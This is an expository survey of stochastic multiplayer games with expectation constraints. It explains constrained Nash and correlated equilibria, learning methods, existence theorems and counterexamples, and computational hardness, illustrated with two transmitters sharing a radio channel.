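# Stochastic Multiplayer Games with Expectation Constraints: Equilibria, Offline Learning and Guarantees

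## Players, limits on expected cost, and what counts as a solution

A stochastic multiplayer game with expectation constraints models several decision-makers, or players, who each pursue their own objective under uncertainty and must keep the expected value of one or more costs at or below a limit. A player may be a manufacturer choosing how much to produce before it knows demand, an advertiser bidding from a budget, or a radio with a small battery. Each player's earnings depend on chance and on the others' choices, and often its costs do too. Because the limit applies to an expected value, a single outcome may exceed it. For example, a radio that must keep its collision probability at 0.1 will still have some collisions, and may have many in some hours.

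The model draws on economics and operations research. In economics, Gerard Debreu wrote in 1952 about a "social equilibrium" among players whose available strategies depend on one another's choices, and J. B. Rosen in 1965 studied games whose players share a set of constraints. Boufous, El-Azouzi and colleagues recount this history in *Constrained Correlated Equilibria* (2023), and Facchinei and Kanzow (2007) surveyed the large literature on such "generalised" games. Operations research contributed the constrained Markov decision process, in which a single decision-maker moves through a sequence of states, picks an action in each, and maximises expected reward while keeping expected cost under a limit. A constrained Markov game places several such decision-makers in one environment. Feng, Dorothy and Fu date this model to 2000 in *Learning Nash Equilibrium of Markov Potential Games with a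 Shared Constraint*.

### Two transmitters on one channel

Two transmitters share a radio channel. In each time slot, the first sends with probability p and the second independently sends with probability q. A message gets through only if the other transmitter is silent, so the first succeeds with probability p(1 − q) and the second with probability q(1 − p). Each transmitter's objective is to maximize its own success rate.

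Without any limit, sending more often never hurts the sender, because raising p raises p(1 − q) when q is below 1 and changes nothing when q equals 1. If both transmitters reason this way, they send in every slot, and nothing gets through because every slot is a collision.

Now suppose that each player may send at most 40% of the time, perhaps to save its battery. Each still wants to send as often as it can, so both send with probability 0.4. Each then succeeds with probability 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, which is higher than when there were no limits.

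*Constrained cost-coupled stochastic games with independent state processes* (Altman, Avrachenkov and colleagues, 2008) describes a practical counterpart to the toy example, in which mobile terminals transmit to one base station. Each terminal's signal interferes with the others', and each terminal has a limit on its average transmission power.

### Objective, expected cost and limit

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Write π for all the players' policies together and π₋ᵢ for the policies of everyone except player i. Player i has an expected reward Vᵢ(π), which it wants to make large, an expected cost Cᵢ(π), and a limit bᵢ. The expectation constraint is

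Cᵢ(π) ≤ bᵢ.

A player with several limits has one such inequality for each. For the first transmitter under the 40% rule, V₁ = p(1 − q), C₁ = p and b₁ = 0.4.

In a one-shot stochastic game, each player decides once. The randomness may come from the players' own coin-flips, as with the transmitters, or from the world. In *Offline Learning of Decision Functions in Multiplayer Games with Expectation Constraints*, Huang and Hu (2024) study a version in which each player first sees features X, such as the season or the state of the economy, but not the quantity Y it needs to know, such as demand. Each player therefore chooses a function that turns X into a decision, and the player's objective and cost are expectations over X and Y. In their example, the players are manufacturers whose total output affects what each pays for raw materials. A constraint of this form can also express a limit on conditional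 value-at-risk (CVaR), the average loss in the worst given fraction of cases.

A Markov game adds time and a state. At step t the players see the state sₜ and choose a joint action aₜ. They collect rewards and costs that depend on both, and the odds of the next state depend on both as well. If play stops after H steps,

Vᵢ(π) = E[ Σₜ rᵢ(sₜ, aₜ) ] and Cᵢ(π) = E[ Σₜ cᵢ(sₜ, aₜ) ], summed over t = 1, …, H.

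*Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Alatur, He and colleagues, 2023) uses this finite-horizon form with costs between 0 and 1 per step, so a limit lies between 0 and H. With one player, the game is a constrained Markov decision process. With H = 1, a single state and finitely many actions, it is a one-shot game. In the transmitter example, a state might record who has a message waiting or how good each radio link is. If the transmitters share the channel for ten slots and the limit on expected collisions is 1, they can accept a 0.1 chance of a collision in every slot, or collide once for certain and avoid collisions in the other nine.

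Some work sets a minimum on expected utility instead of a maximum on expected cost. Ni, Maddux and Kamgarpour (2025), in *On characterization and existence of constrained correlated equilibria in Markov games*, require the expected total of a utility g to be at least c. If g is between 0 and 1 at every step, this is equivalent to defining a cost of 1 − g per step and limiting the expected total cost to H − c.

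Games without a fixed end need a different way to total costs. Discounting gives the cost t periods ahead a weight of γᵗ, with γ below 1. At γ = 0.9 the weights sum to 10, so a steady collision rate of 0.1 has a discounted total of 1. Ten certain collisions in the first ten slots have a total of about 6.5, even if no more follow. Jordan, Barakat and He (2024), in *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games*, use a similar total, in which the game ends after each step with some positive probability and costs accumulate until it does. Altman and colleagues instead use the long-run average, the limit of total expected cost divided by T as T grows, which the ten opening collisions do not affect. A limit such as "at most 1" is therefore meaningful only if it specifies which of these measures it applies to.

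### Whose cost, and whose limit

The simplest limits concern a player's own behaviour. Under the 40% rule, for example, what the first transmitter may do doesn't depend on what the second does. The constraints of Huang and Hu have this form, and so do those of Maddux and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Multi-Agent Learning in Contextual Games under Unknown Constraints*, where feasibility depends on a player's own action and on a context that everyone observes. Players in these games still affect one another's rewards, but not what the others are allowed to do.

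A playerwise constraint binds one player, but its cost may depend on what the others do. Suppose the first transmitter must keep the collision probability pq at or below 0.1, while the second has only its 40% rule. As long as the first leaves any slots free, the second does best by sending with probability 0.4, since its own limit doesn't depend on collisions. The first alone must limit the collisions that both cause, so it has to hold p to 0.25. The success rates are then 0.15 for the first and 0.30 for the second.

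Under a common constraint, all players share a single limit. If a regulator caps pq at 0.1 for the whole channel, the first transmitter may send with probability up to 0.1/q, which is 0.5 if q = 0.2 but 0.2 if q = 0.5. The second transmitter's limit is likewise 0.1/p, so each player's options depend on the other's choice. Alatur and colleagues motivate this case with cars at an intersection, where nobody can tell from one car's action alone whether there will be a crash. Jordan and colleagues also assume one cost function for all players, and leave the case of differing costs, which they consider harder, to future work.

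### Constrained Nash equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies from which no player gains by changing its own policy alone. With constraints, the definition has to settle which changes count. A product policy π*, one under which the players randomise independently, is a constrained Nash equilibrium if

- Cᵢ(π*) ≤ bᵢ for every player i, and
- Vᵢ(πᵢ, π*₋ᵢ) ≤ Vᵢ(π*) for every player i and every alternative πᵢ that satisfies Cᵢ(πᵢ, π*₋ᵢ) ≤ bᵢ.

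Altman and colleagues use this definition, with costs to minimise instead of rewards. They compute each player's best response with a linear program, because fixing the other players' policies leaves that player with an ordinary constrained Markov decision process.

The second condition tests a deviation only against the deviating player's own limits. At the pair (0.5, 0.2), the collision probability is 0.1. Under the common limit, neither transmitter can send more without breaking its constraint, and sending less lowers its success rate, so the pair is an equilibrium. Under the playerwise version, the second transmitter can raise its sending probability from 0.2 to 0.4, which doubles its success rate from 0.1 to 0.2 and raises the collision probability to 0.2. This breaks only the first transmitter's limit, so the deviation is allowed and the pair is not an equilibrium, even though the first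 transmitter's constraint is the same in both versions.

The same argument covers every pair with pq = 0.1 under the common limit. Since p(1 − q) = p − pq, the first transmitter succeeds with probability p − 0.1 and the second with probability q − 0.1. The equilibria form a curve, and these are some points on it:

| p | q | First succeeds | Second succeeds | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
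| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.316 | 0.316 | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.432 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

(There are also some degenerate equilibria off the curve, in which one transmitter always sends and the other, which cannot succeed anyway, sends less than 10% of the time.)

Although the two transmitters are identical, one can do four times as well as the other, or take everything. The even split is the fairest point on the curve but also has the lowest total. The equilibrium conditions don't favour any point over another, a difficulty usually called equilibrium selection. It didn't arise under the 40% rule, which had a single equilibrium. A common limit makes it worse than an ordinary coordination problem, because players who aim for different equilibria can break the limit. If the first transmitter plays its part of the equilibrium (0.5, 0.2) and the second plays its part of (0.2,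 0.5), both send half the time and collide with probability 0.25, two and a half times the limit.

Boufous and colleagues list the usual ways to prevent that, which are agreements, self-restraint and outside enforcement such as regulation, and then set the problem aside, as most of the theory does. An equilibrium of this kind is a point where the players could stay, but it does not explain how they come to respect the limit on the way there. Whether such a point exists depends on further conditions, typically that each player can always meet its own limits with room to spare.

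### Correlated equilibrium

Players can do better if a mediator coordinates them. In a correlated equilibrium, the mediator draws a joint action from a known distribution and privately tells each player its own part. A player may then modify the instruction, for instance by sending when told to stay silent. A joint distribution is a constrained correlated equilibrium if it is feasible and no player can do better by modifying its instructions in a way that still satisfies its own constraints. In a Markov game, the same definition applies to a correlated policy.

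Under the 40% rule, a device can tell the first transmitter alone to send in 40% of slots, the second alone in another 40%, and neither in the remaining 20%. Each then succeeds with probability 0.4 instead of 0.24. When a transmitter is told to stay silent, the channel is free a third of the time. But the transmitter has already used its whole allowance, so to send in one of these slots it would have to give up one where success is certain. Without the 40% rule, the arrangement would not be an equilibrium, because a transmitter could raise its success probability by 0.2 by sending in every slot. A constrained correlated equilibrium therefore need not be a correlated equilibrium of the unconstrained game, as Boufous and colleagues found with a different example.

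Limits on expected cost also upset a familiar fact. In an unconstrained game, tossing a public coin to choose between two Nash equilibria always produces a correlated equilibrium. Let the transmitters do this under the common collision limit, playing (0.5, 0.2) on heads and (0.2, 0.5) on tails. The overall collision probability is 0.1 and each succeeds with probability 0.25. But the first transmitter can now send always on heads and never on tails. Collisions stay at 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 and its success rate rises to 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. It has moved its collision allowance to where the channel is emptier. (If the device keeps the coin hidden and tells each transmitter only "send" or "silent", this gain disappears.)

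Neither half of that deviation works alone, because sending more on heads breaks the limit and sending less on tails only loses messages. Boufous and colleagues found the same thing in a constrained version of the game of Chicken, where a player earning 3.67 cannot gain by any feasible change in its response to one signal but can earn 4.33 by changing its responses to both. In unconstrained games, checking whether a player can gain by changing its response to one signal at a time is enough, and well-known learning methods rely on this. Boufous and colleagues suggest that learning constrained correlated equilibria may need a different notion of regret.

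The strength of the definition also depends on which modifications it permits. Chen, Ma and Zhou (2022), in *Finding Correlated Equilibrium of Constrained Markov Game*, proposed correlated equilibrium as a substitute for Nash equilibrium in constrained Markov games. Ni and colleagues credit them with showing that a definition restricted to deterministic modifications is strictly weaker. For example, a transmitter with a little allowance left over can use it by sending with a small probability when told to be silent, but a deterministic modification would have it either always send or never send. Ni and colleagues proved that the definition is not weakened if modifications depend only on the current state and instruction, provided that they can randomise.

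A coarse correlated equilibrium is a weaker requirement because it only has to be stable against deviations that do not depend on the device's instruction, such as "send with probability 0.3 whatever the device recommends".

### Approximate solutions

Algorithms rarely find an exact equilibrium. When there are constraints, a player may still be able to gain by deviating, or an expected cost may exceed its limit. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria in Generalized Games*, set a separate tolerance for each of these errors. In their approximate equilibrium, every expected cost exceeds its limit by at most ν, and no player can gain more than ε by a deviation that also exceeds that player's limits by at most ν. For example, under the common collision limit with p = q = 0.35, the collision probability is 0.1225, and ν = 0.03 covers the excess.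 A transmitter may then deviate up to a collision probability of 0.13, so it can raise its own sending probability to about 0.371 and gain about 0.014.

Other papers define an approximate solution differently. Alatur and colleagues, like Jordan and colleagues, require the policy and all deviations to satisfy the constraints exactly, and allow a tolerance only for the gain. Feng and colleagues report a gap and a violation for the policy their algorithm returns, and measure the gap against deviations that respect the limit. By that measure, (0.35, 0.35) looks better than an equilibrium because its gap is negative. The best deviation within the limit would cut a transmitter's success rate from about 0.228 to 0.186, since the transmitter already gains from breaking the limit. A small gap therefore indicates a good solution only when the violation is also small.

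### Occupancy measures

Much of the theory uses occupancy measures in place of policies. The occupancy measure dₜ(s, a) of a policy is the probability that at step t the game is in state s and the players take joint action a. Player i's expected reward is the sum of dₜ(s, a) rᵢ(s, a) over all steps, states and actions, and expected cost has the same form. Both are linear in d but generally not in the players' separate policies.

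For the transmitters in a single slot, d consists of four probabilities. Under the policy (0.5, 0.2), both send with probability 0.1, only the first sends with probability 0.4, only the second with probability 0.1, and neither with probability 0.4. With a correlated policy, the players can produce any four non-negative numbers that sum to 1. This set is convex, meaning that the average of two members is also a member, and it stays convex when a linear limit removes part of it. Independent players can produce only combinations in which the probability of both sending is the product of the two sending rates. Averaging the occupancy measures of (0.5, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.5) gives one in which each transmitter sends 35% of the time and the collision probability is 0.1. Independent players sending at those rates would collide with probability 0.35 × 0.35 = 0.1225, which is over the limit. Ni and colleagues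 give this difference as the reason their existence proof for correlated equilibria does not carry over to Nash equilibria.

### Learning by play and learning from records

So far the players have known the game. Players who have to learn it can be judged by their regret while learning, which is how much more a player could have earned in hindsight with the best fixed alternative allowed to it. Maddux and Kamgarpour's definition holds the other players' actions fixed and considers only alternatives that satisfy the player's constraints. Suppose that over 100 slots the second transmitter sends with probability 0.2, and the first, under the 40% rule, sends with probability 0.3. The first transmitter's expected number of successes is 24. Sending with probability 0.4 would have raised it to 32, so its regret is 8. The shortfall against sending in every slot would be 56, but the rule forbids that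 alternative.

Maddux and Kamgarpour measure constraint violation by adding up only the excesses, Σₜ max(0, costₜ − limit), so a round under the limit cannot cancel one over it. For example, a transmitter that alternates between sending probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 for 100 slots meets the 40% rule on average, so its deviations from the limit sum to zero. Its violation is still 50 × 0.2 = 10, because the 50 slots at 0.6 each exceed the limit by 0.2. Maddux and Kamgarpour call a strategy no-regret if regret divided by the number of rounds tends to zero, and no-violation if the accumulated excess divided by the number of rounds does too.

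Regret is a natural measure for online learning, in which players act, observe the result and adjust. What they observe depends on the protocol. In the one used by Jordan and colleagues, each player sees the shared state and its own action, reward and cost, but never the others' actions. In Maddux and Kamgarpour's, each player sees the others' actions but gets only noisy readings of its own reward and constraint values.

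Offline learning uses only a fixed dataset. Huang and Hu start from n independent recorded pairs of X and Y, replace every expectation in the game with an average over the records, and solve the resulting game, a method known as sample average approximation. They recommend offline learning for safety-critical uses such as collision avoidance in self-driving cars, where people want to check the data and the performance in advance.

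Sampling error in the records can cause a player to violate its constraint. Suppose each transmission drains a random amount of battery, 1 unit on average, and a transmitter may use 0.4 units per slot in expectation. If the drain in its log happens to average 0.95, it will compute a permitted sending rate of 0.4/0.95, or about 0.42. Sending at that rate satisfies the constraint on the logged data, but in play it uses about 0.42 units per slot in expectation, slightly over the limit. An online learner could correct the rate by continuing to measure the drain, but an offline learner keeps the rate it computed.

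## Proofs and counterexamples on whether an equilibrium exists and can be computed

Fink proved in 1964 that every unconstrained discounted game with finitely many states and actions has a Nash equilibrium in stationary policies, which use the same rule every time a state recurs. Limits on expected cost remove that guarantee. In 2000 Eitan Altman and Adam Shwartz found a condition that restores it, and much of the later work on existence either relies on their condition or tries to weaken it.

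### Altman and Shwartz's theorem

The theorem covers games with finitely many states and actions, in which players discount their rewards and costs or average them over the long run. Each player may have its own cost limits, and its costs may depend on everyone's actions. Such a game has a constrained Nash equilibrium in stationary policies if it satisfies the strong Slater condition, which means that whatever the others play, each player has a response that keeps all its expected costs strictly below their limits.

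A small game illustrates the proof. It has the first transmitter from the earlier example, which sends with probability p and must keep its collision probability at or below 0.1, but a jammer replaces the second. The jammer sends with probability q and has no constraint of its own. It gains half a unit when it hits a transmission and loses half a unit when it sends into silence, so its expected payoff is q(p − ½). The strong Slater condition holds because the transmitter can always stay silent, which brings its collision probability to 0.

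Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2021), in *Stationary Markov Nash equilibria for nonzero-sum constrained ARAT Markov games*, outline how the proof goes. Fix everyone's policy except player i's. Player i then faces an ordinary constrained Markov decision process. Let r(s, a), c(s, a) and P(s′ | s, a) be its reward, its cost and the odds of the next state when it takes action a in state s, averaged over what the others do there. Let ρ(s, a) be the occupancy measure of its own actions, with weight (1 − γ)γᵗ on period t so that everything sums to 1, and let η be the distribution of the first state. Player i's best responses are the solutions of a linear programme, which is a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints:

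maximise Σ ρ(s, a) r(s, a), subject to

- Σ ρ(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ bᵢ,
- Σₐ ρ(s′, a) = (1 − γ) η(s′) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) ρ(s, a) for every state s′,
- ρ(s, a) ≥ 0.

The middle line ensures that a player can be in a state only if it started there or moved there. Dividing ρ(s, a) by the sum of ρ over all actions in state s converts a solution into a policy. The jammer game has one state, so the transmitter maximises p(1 − q) subject to pq ≤ 0.1. The solution is p = 0.1/q, or p = 1 if q is below 0.1.

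The next step is to show that if the other players' policies converge, and player i's optimal responses to them converge too, then the limiting response is optimal against the limiting policies. For this step, Altman and Shwartz drew on a 1967 theory by Dantzig, Folkman and Shapiro about how the solutions of an optimisation problem change with its data.

This step requires the room to spare. Suppose a response ρ meets the limit and another response ρ̄ is below it by δ. The mixture (1 − ε)ρ + ερ̄ is below the limit by at least εδ, so it remains feasible as long as the other players' changes raise its cost by less than εδ. After a small enough change, every response that was feasible therefore still has a feasible response close to it. For example, if the jammer moves from q = 0.2 to q = 0.21, the transmitter can stay within its limit by mixing about 5% silence into its old policy, which lowers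 p from 0.5 to 0.476. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau later proved the same property for games that end in an absorbing state, in *Nash equilibria for total expected reward absorbing Markov games* (2023).

The last step is a fixed-point argument. It converts one occupancy measure per player into policies, then solves each player's linear programme against the others' policies. Each player's set of optimal solutions is convex, because the average of two optimal solutions is also optimal. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem applies to maps that assign to each point of a compact convex set a non-empty convex subset of that set, with no breaks of the kind just excluded. For any such map, some point belongs to the set assigned to it. At such a point, every player's policy is a best response within its limits, so the policies form a constrained Nash equilibrium.

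In the example, the jammer's best response is q = 0 if p is below 0.5 and q = 1 if p is above 0.5. At p = 0.5 the jammer is indifferent, so every q from 0 to 1 is a best response. The two players' best responses intersect only at p = 0.5 and q = 0.2, so this is the only equilibrium.

Singh and Hemachandra (2012), in *A mathematical programming based characterization of Nash equilibria*, point out that games with long-run average costs also need to be irreducible, meaning roughly that the players can get from any state to any other whatever policies they use. Suppose instead that a player leaves state A with probability ε per period and can never return. The long-run fraction of time the player spends in A is zero if ε is positive, however small, and one if ε is zero. Because of this jump, the continuity argument fails. Altman and colleagues (2008) add that equilibrium strategies in stochastic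 games may in general have to depend on the whole history of play, so the theorem's guarantee of stationary strategies is a real achievement.

### A limit with no room to spare

If the transmitter's collision limit is lowered from 0.1 to 0, the transmitter can still meet the limit by staying silent but can never stay strictly below it, so the strong Slater condition fails. Only p = 0 is feasible for any positive q, but at q = 0 no collision can occur, so every p from 0 to 1 is feasible. The transmitter's best response therefore jumps from 0 to 1 when q reaches 0.

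The game now has no equilibrium. If the jammer sends at all, the transmitter must be silent, and the jammer would rather stop. If the jammer never sends, the transmitter always sends, and the jammer would rather start. A mediator can't help because it can never have both send. It could only tell the jammer to send while the transmitter is silent, and the jammer would refuse. The jammer would then never send, which is the second case again.

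By contrast, p = ½ and q = 2b is an equilibrium for any positive limit b below ½. With b = 0.001, the jammer sends only 0.2% of the time, which is enough to limit the transmitter to sending half the time. As b shrinks to 0, these equilibria approach p = ½ and q = 0, but at q = 0 the transmitter can send all the time.

An equilibrium can still exist when the strong Slater condition fails. Suppose that two ordinary transmitters, each trying to get its own messages through, must avoid collisions altogether. The condition fails because neither can be strictly below a limit of zero collisions. But if one always sends and the other never does, neither can get more messages through within its limit, so this is an equilibrium.

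### Ni and colleagues' counterexample

The jammer game does have approximate equilibria. For example, p = ½ and q = 0.002 is one if the players may exceed the limit by 0.001. Ni and colleagues constructed a game that doesn't have even an approximate equilibrium.

Two players each choose action 1 or action 2. Both earn 1 if player 1 chooses 1 and player 2 chooses 2, an outcome written (1, 2), and otherwise both earn 0. Player 1 pays a cost of 1 unless the outcome is (1, 1), and its expected cost may be at most ½. Player 2 pays a cost of 1 unless the outcome is (1, 2), with a limit of ⅔. (Ni and colleagues write these as floors: the outcome (1, 1) must have probability at least ½ and (1, 2) at least ⅓.)

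Both players can meet their limits at once, for example if player 1 always chooses 1 and player 2 tosses a fair coin, so that each outcome has probability ½. But player 2 can then raise its reward from ½ to 1 and lower its cost to 0 by always choosing 2. This also raises player 1's cost to 1, twice the limit, but under the definition, a deviation has to meet only the limits of the player who makes it.

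The same deviation raises player 2's reward under every feasible policy, including correlated ones. Let x be the probability of (1, 1) and y the probability of (1, 2). If player 2 switches to always choosing 2, every (1, 1) becomes (1, 2), so its reward rises from y to x + y. Player 1's limit requires x to be at least ½, so the gain is at least ½. Therefore no constrained correlated equilibrium exists, and neither does a constrained Nash equilibrium, because independent play is a special case of correlated play.

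This game violates the strong Slater condition. If player 2 always chooses 2, player 1 can't reach (1, 1), so it has no feasible response, let alone a strictly feasible one. Ni and colleagues conclude that the condition is "necessary" for playerwise constraints, but the example shows only that an equilibrium may not exist without it. The two transmitters with a collision limit of zero also violate the condition, yet they have an equilibrium.

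### When everyone has the same limits

The problem in this game is that player 2 is allowed to break player 1's limit. If both limits applied to both players, player 2 could not choose 2 more than half the time, and the coin toss would be an equilibrium. The players here have the same reward, and under common constraints they would also have the same feasible set. The best feasible policy would then be an equilibrium, because any allowed deviation would lead to another feasible policy, which can't have a higher reward.

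When players' rewards conflict, proving existence takes a different argument. For one-shot games, Boufous and colleagues show that a constrained correlated equilibrium exists if the set of feasible joint distributions is compact and convex. Limits on expected cost always produce such a set, so an equilibrium exists whenever at least one distribution is feasible. They also show that a correlation device that draws a joint action and tells each player its part can produce every constrained correlated equilibrium distribution, so more general signals are unnecessary. But as Ni and colleagues point out, the existence result allows for only deterministic deviations and so concerns the weaker kind of equilibrium.

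Ni and colleagues set out to prove that an equilibrium exists in Markov games with randomised deviations. They consider the strong Slater condition often unrealistic, since in traffic it would mean that each vehicle can avoid a collision whatever the other vehicles do. Their replacement condition applies to policies at which some common limit is met exactly. At these policies, each player must be able to mix all the deterministic ways of modifying its instructions, giving each a positive weight, and still satisfy the limits, though it doesn't have to get strictly below any of them. With one state and two actions, there are four such modifications: obey, always choose 1, always choose 2, and do the opposite.

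They give an example that meets this condition but not the strong Slater condition. Two players have two actions each, and each of the four joint actions must have probability at least ¼. Only the uniform distribution is feasible, and it meets every constraint with equality, so the strong Slater condition fails. The weaker condition holds because a player who starts from the uniform distribution and gives each of the four modifications weight ¼ ends up at the uniform distribution again. The uniform distribution is also an equilibrium, because no deviation leads to another feasible distribution.

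This condition isn't necessary either. When both limits in the earlier game are common, player 1 can't give any weight to "always choose 2" at the coin-toss equilibrium, because the probability of (1, 1) would fall below ½.

They prove that a Markov game with common constraints has a constrained correlated equilibrium whenever the weaker condition holds. For each player, the proof defines a map that moves the current occupancy measure part of the way towards that player's best feasible modification, in proportion to what the player can gain. The map leaves an occupancy measure unchanged only if the player can gain nothing. Correlated policies make the set of feasible occupancy measures convex, as Kakutani's theorem requires.

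However, the posted proof has a gap where it combines the players. It takes the union of the sets that the separate maps produce. A point in the union need belong to only one of these sets, so a fixed point would show only that some player has nothing to gain, not that every player does. A union of convex sets also need not be convex, and Kakutani's theorem is false without convexity. For example, the map on the interval from 0 to 1 that sends every number below ½ to 1, every number above ½ to 0, and ½ itself to both 0 and 1 has no fixed point. The paper's existence theorem may well be true, but this argument doesn't establish it. Where the strong Slater condition holds, existence follows from Altman and Shwartz. Ni and colleagues leave constrained Nash equilibria under a weaker condition to future work.

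### Which deviations need checking

The theorem by Ni and colleagues mentioned earlier doesn't depend on that proof. They showed that in a Markov game it is enough to check randomised modifications based only on the current time, state and instruction. They also showed that checking lotteries over deterministic modifications of that kind, where the player draws one at the start and keeps to it, gives exactly the same equilibria.

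A deviating player gains nothing from using the history, because the mediator draws a new joint action at every step from a distribution that depends only on the time and state. Given the state and the player's own instruction, earlier events provide no further information about the other players' current instructions. The player therefore faces a constrained Markov decision process whose state combines the game's state with the instruction. Any policy that uses the history has the same occupancy measure as some policy that doesn't, and hence the same expected reward and costs.

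Lotteries over deterministic modifications are convenient in proofs but impractical to compute, since a game with two actions, three states and ten steps has 4³⁰, or about 10¹⁸, such modifications. In the same game, the randomised class leads to a linear programme with only 120 occupancy variables, one for each combination of step, state, instruction and action. Checking whether a given policy is a constrained correlated equilibrium therefore takes little computation for each player. The result also allows a learning algorithm to ignore history-dependent deviations when it measures regret. Ni and colleagues note that this contradicts a 2024 conjecture by Cai and colleagues.

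### Infinite state spaces and other objectives

Altman and Shwartz's proof doesn't extend directly to games with a continuum of states, such as battery levels, prices or positions. One difficulty is that when each player's policy converges, the limit can lose the coordination between players. Suppose the battery levels are divided into thin slices, and two players both choose action 1 in every other slice and action 2 in the rest. As the slices get thinner, each player's policy looks more and more like a coin toss at every level. But the players' actions always match, while two independent coin tosses match only half the time.

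Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau avoid this by assuming that rewards, costs and transition probabilities are additive, meaning that each is a sum of terms that involve one player's action at a time, so whether the players match makes no difference. Under this assumption, the Slater condition and some continuity requirements, they prove that discounted games on general state spaces have constrained Nash equilibria in stationary policies. The assumption is strong, and the transmitters' game doesn't satisfy it because their success rate p(1 − q) contains the product pq.

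Without additivity, a stationary equilibrium may not exist. Levy and McLennan found an unconstrained game with a continuum of states that has none. *On Approximate and Weak Correlated Equilibria in Constrained Discounted Stochastic Games* (Jaśkiewicz and Nowak, 2022) adapts their example to games with constraints, then proves two positive results for games whose costs and transition probabilities vary continuously with the players' actions.

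If each player always has a feasible response, then for every ε > 0 there is a stationary policy that exceeds each limit by at most ε and from which no player can gain more than ε by a feasible deviation. The feasible responses don't have to stay strictly below the limits. The jammer game with a collision limit of zero therefore has such policies. The result doesn't cover Ni and colleagues' game, because player 1 sometimes has no feasible response. Jaśkiewicz and Nowak leave open whether there is always such a policy that doesn't exceed the limits at all.

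They also prove that stationary weak correlated equilibria, another name for stationary coarse correlated equilibria, exist. For this result they do assume that each player can satisfy their constraints with slack, and that the same positive amount of slack is available whatever the other players do.

Gemp and colleagues (2025) introduced convex Markov games, which generalise the players' objectives by letting each player maximise any concave function of its occupancy measure, such as one that rewards visiting many different states. *Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (Barakat, Panageas and Varvitsiotis, 2026) proves that Nash equilibria exist in a still broader class. The main step is to show that the most a player can gain by changing its policy is at most a constant times the largest improvement predicted by the gradient of its objective. So if no small change helps a player, no large change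 does either. The equilibria are therefore the fixed points of a map in which every player takes a small step uphill and returns to the nearest valid policy. This map is continuous and single-valued, so the proof needs only Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which Kakutani's generalises.

These games don't allow expectation constraints. Each player can choose any policy, and the equilibrium condition compares that policy's utility with that of every alternative. Subtracting a penalty for exceeding a limit, such as the squared excess, would keep the objective concave and smooth, but players would still exceed the limit whenever the gain outweighed the penalty. Under a playerwise constraint, the set of valid policies would depend on the other players' choices, which the argument doesn't cover.

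### How hard it is to compute an equilibrium

A fixed-point theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists but doesn't give a practical way to find it. Efficient methods exist for some special games. *Constrained Markov games with transition probabilities controlled by a single player*, by Altman, Sarkar and Solan, reduces one class of two-player zero-sum games (where one player's gain is the other's loss) to a linear programme.

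Singh and Hemachandra study nonzero-sum games, covering two-player games in which one player controls the transitions and games in which each player's state evolves independently of the others'. Every linear programme has a dual, whose value bounds the best achievable value and equals it at the optimum. Singh and Hemachandra combine all the players' programmes and duals into one problem and minimise the total gap between them. The gap is never negative and is zero exactly when every player is making a best response, so the global minima correspond to the equilibria. In the two-player versions where neither player's costs depend on the other's strategy, the problem is quadratic but not convex. An algorithm exists that solves it in a finite number of steps, but general-purpose solvers may stop at a local minimum that is not an equilibrium.

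The evidence suggests that no efficient method exists for computing an equilibrium in games in general. It concerns PPAD, a class of search problems that always have a solution, though finding one may be hard. The standard example is an enormous network of one-way links, in which every node has at most one link in and one link out. Given a node where a path begins, the task is to find a node where some path ends. Such a node must exist, but following the path can take exponentially many steps. A problem is PPAD-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it (one whose running time grows at most as a power of the input's size) would give such an algorithm for every problem in PPAD, and it is PPAD-complete if it also belongs to PPAD. A hardness result of this kind rules out a polynomial-time algorithm only if some problem in PPAD has none.

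Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete even in one-shot games without constraints. Any such game is also a constrained game with limits too loose to matter, so constraints can't make the general problem easier. For other equilibria the answer varies:

| Equilibrium | Without limits | With playerwise limits |
|---|---|---|
| Nash, one-shot game | PPAD-complete | At least as hard |
| Correlated, one-shot game | Polynomial time | Intractable in general |
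| Coarse correlated, discounted Markov game, stationary policy | PPAD-complete | At least as hard |
| Coarse correlated, Markov game, time-dependent policy | Polynomial time | The usual method fails |

The second row shows the effect of adding constraints. In an unconstrained one-shot game, the correlated equilibria are the solutions of a fixed list of linear inequalities. With constraints, the list is no longer fixed, because the policy determines which deviations are feasible. Ni and colleagues cite Bernasconi and colleagues for the result that the problem is intractable with playerwise constraints, and ask whether it is tractable with common constraints.

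The last two rows concern the same kind of equilibrium, but they are consistent because only one allows the policy to change over time. If the policy may change, one can work backwards from the last step, where the players face a one-shot game in each state that a linear programme can solve. The solution gives the value of each state, which turns the step before into another set of one-shot games, and so on to the beginning. A discounted game has no last step, but one can cut it off when little weight remains. At γ = 0.9, less than 1% of the total weight is left after 44 steps.

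A stationary policy uses the same rule at every step. The value of each state depends on that rule, and whether the rule is an equilibrium depends on those values. There is no last step to work backward from, so finding an equilibrium means finding a fixed point.

Earlier hardness proofs for stationary policies used games in which only one player acts in each state, so correlation has no effect and coarse correlated equilibria reduce to Nash equilibria. Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games*, show that the hardness doesn't depend on this restriction. Computing a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium remains PPAD-complete with two players, two actions each, and one player in sole control of the transitions. If the equilibrium must hold from every starting state, even a fixed, moderate accuracy is hard to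 reach. If it need only hold on average over starting states, they prove hardness at fixed accuracy under an additional conjecture, and without the conjecture only for accuracies that become finer as the game grows. In these single-controller games, learning algorithms can find a coarse correlated equilibrium efficiently if the players may share one random draw at the outset and use it throughout.

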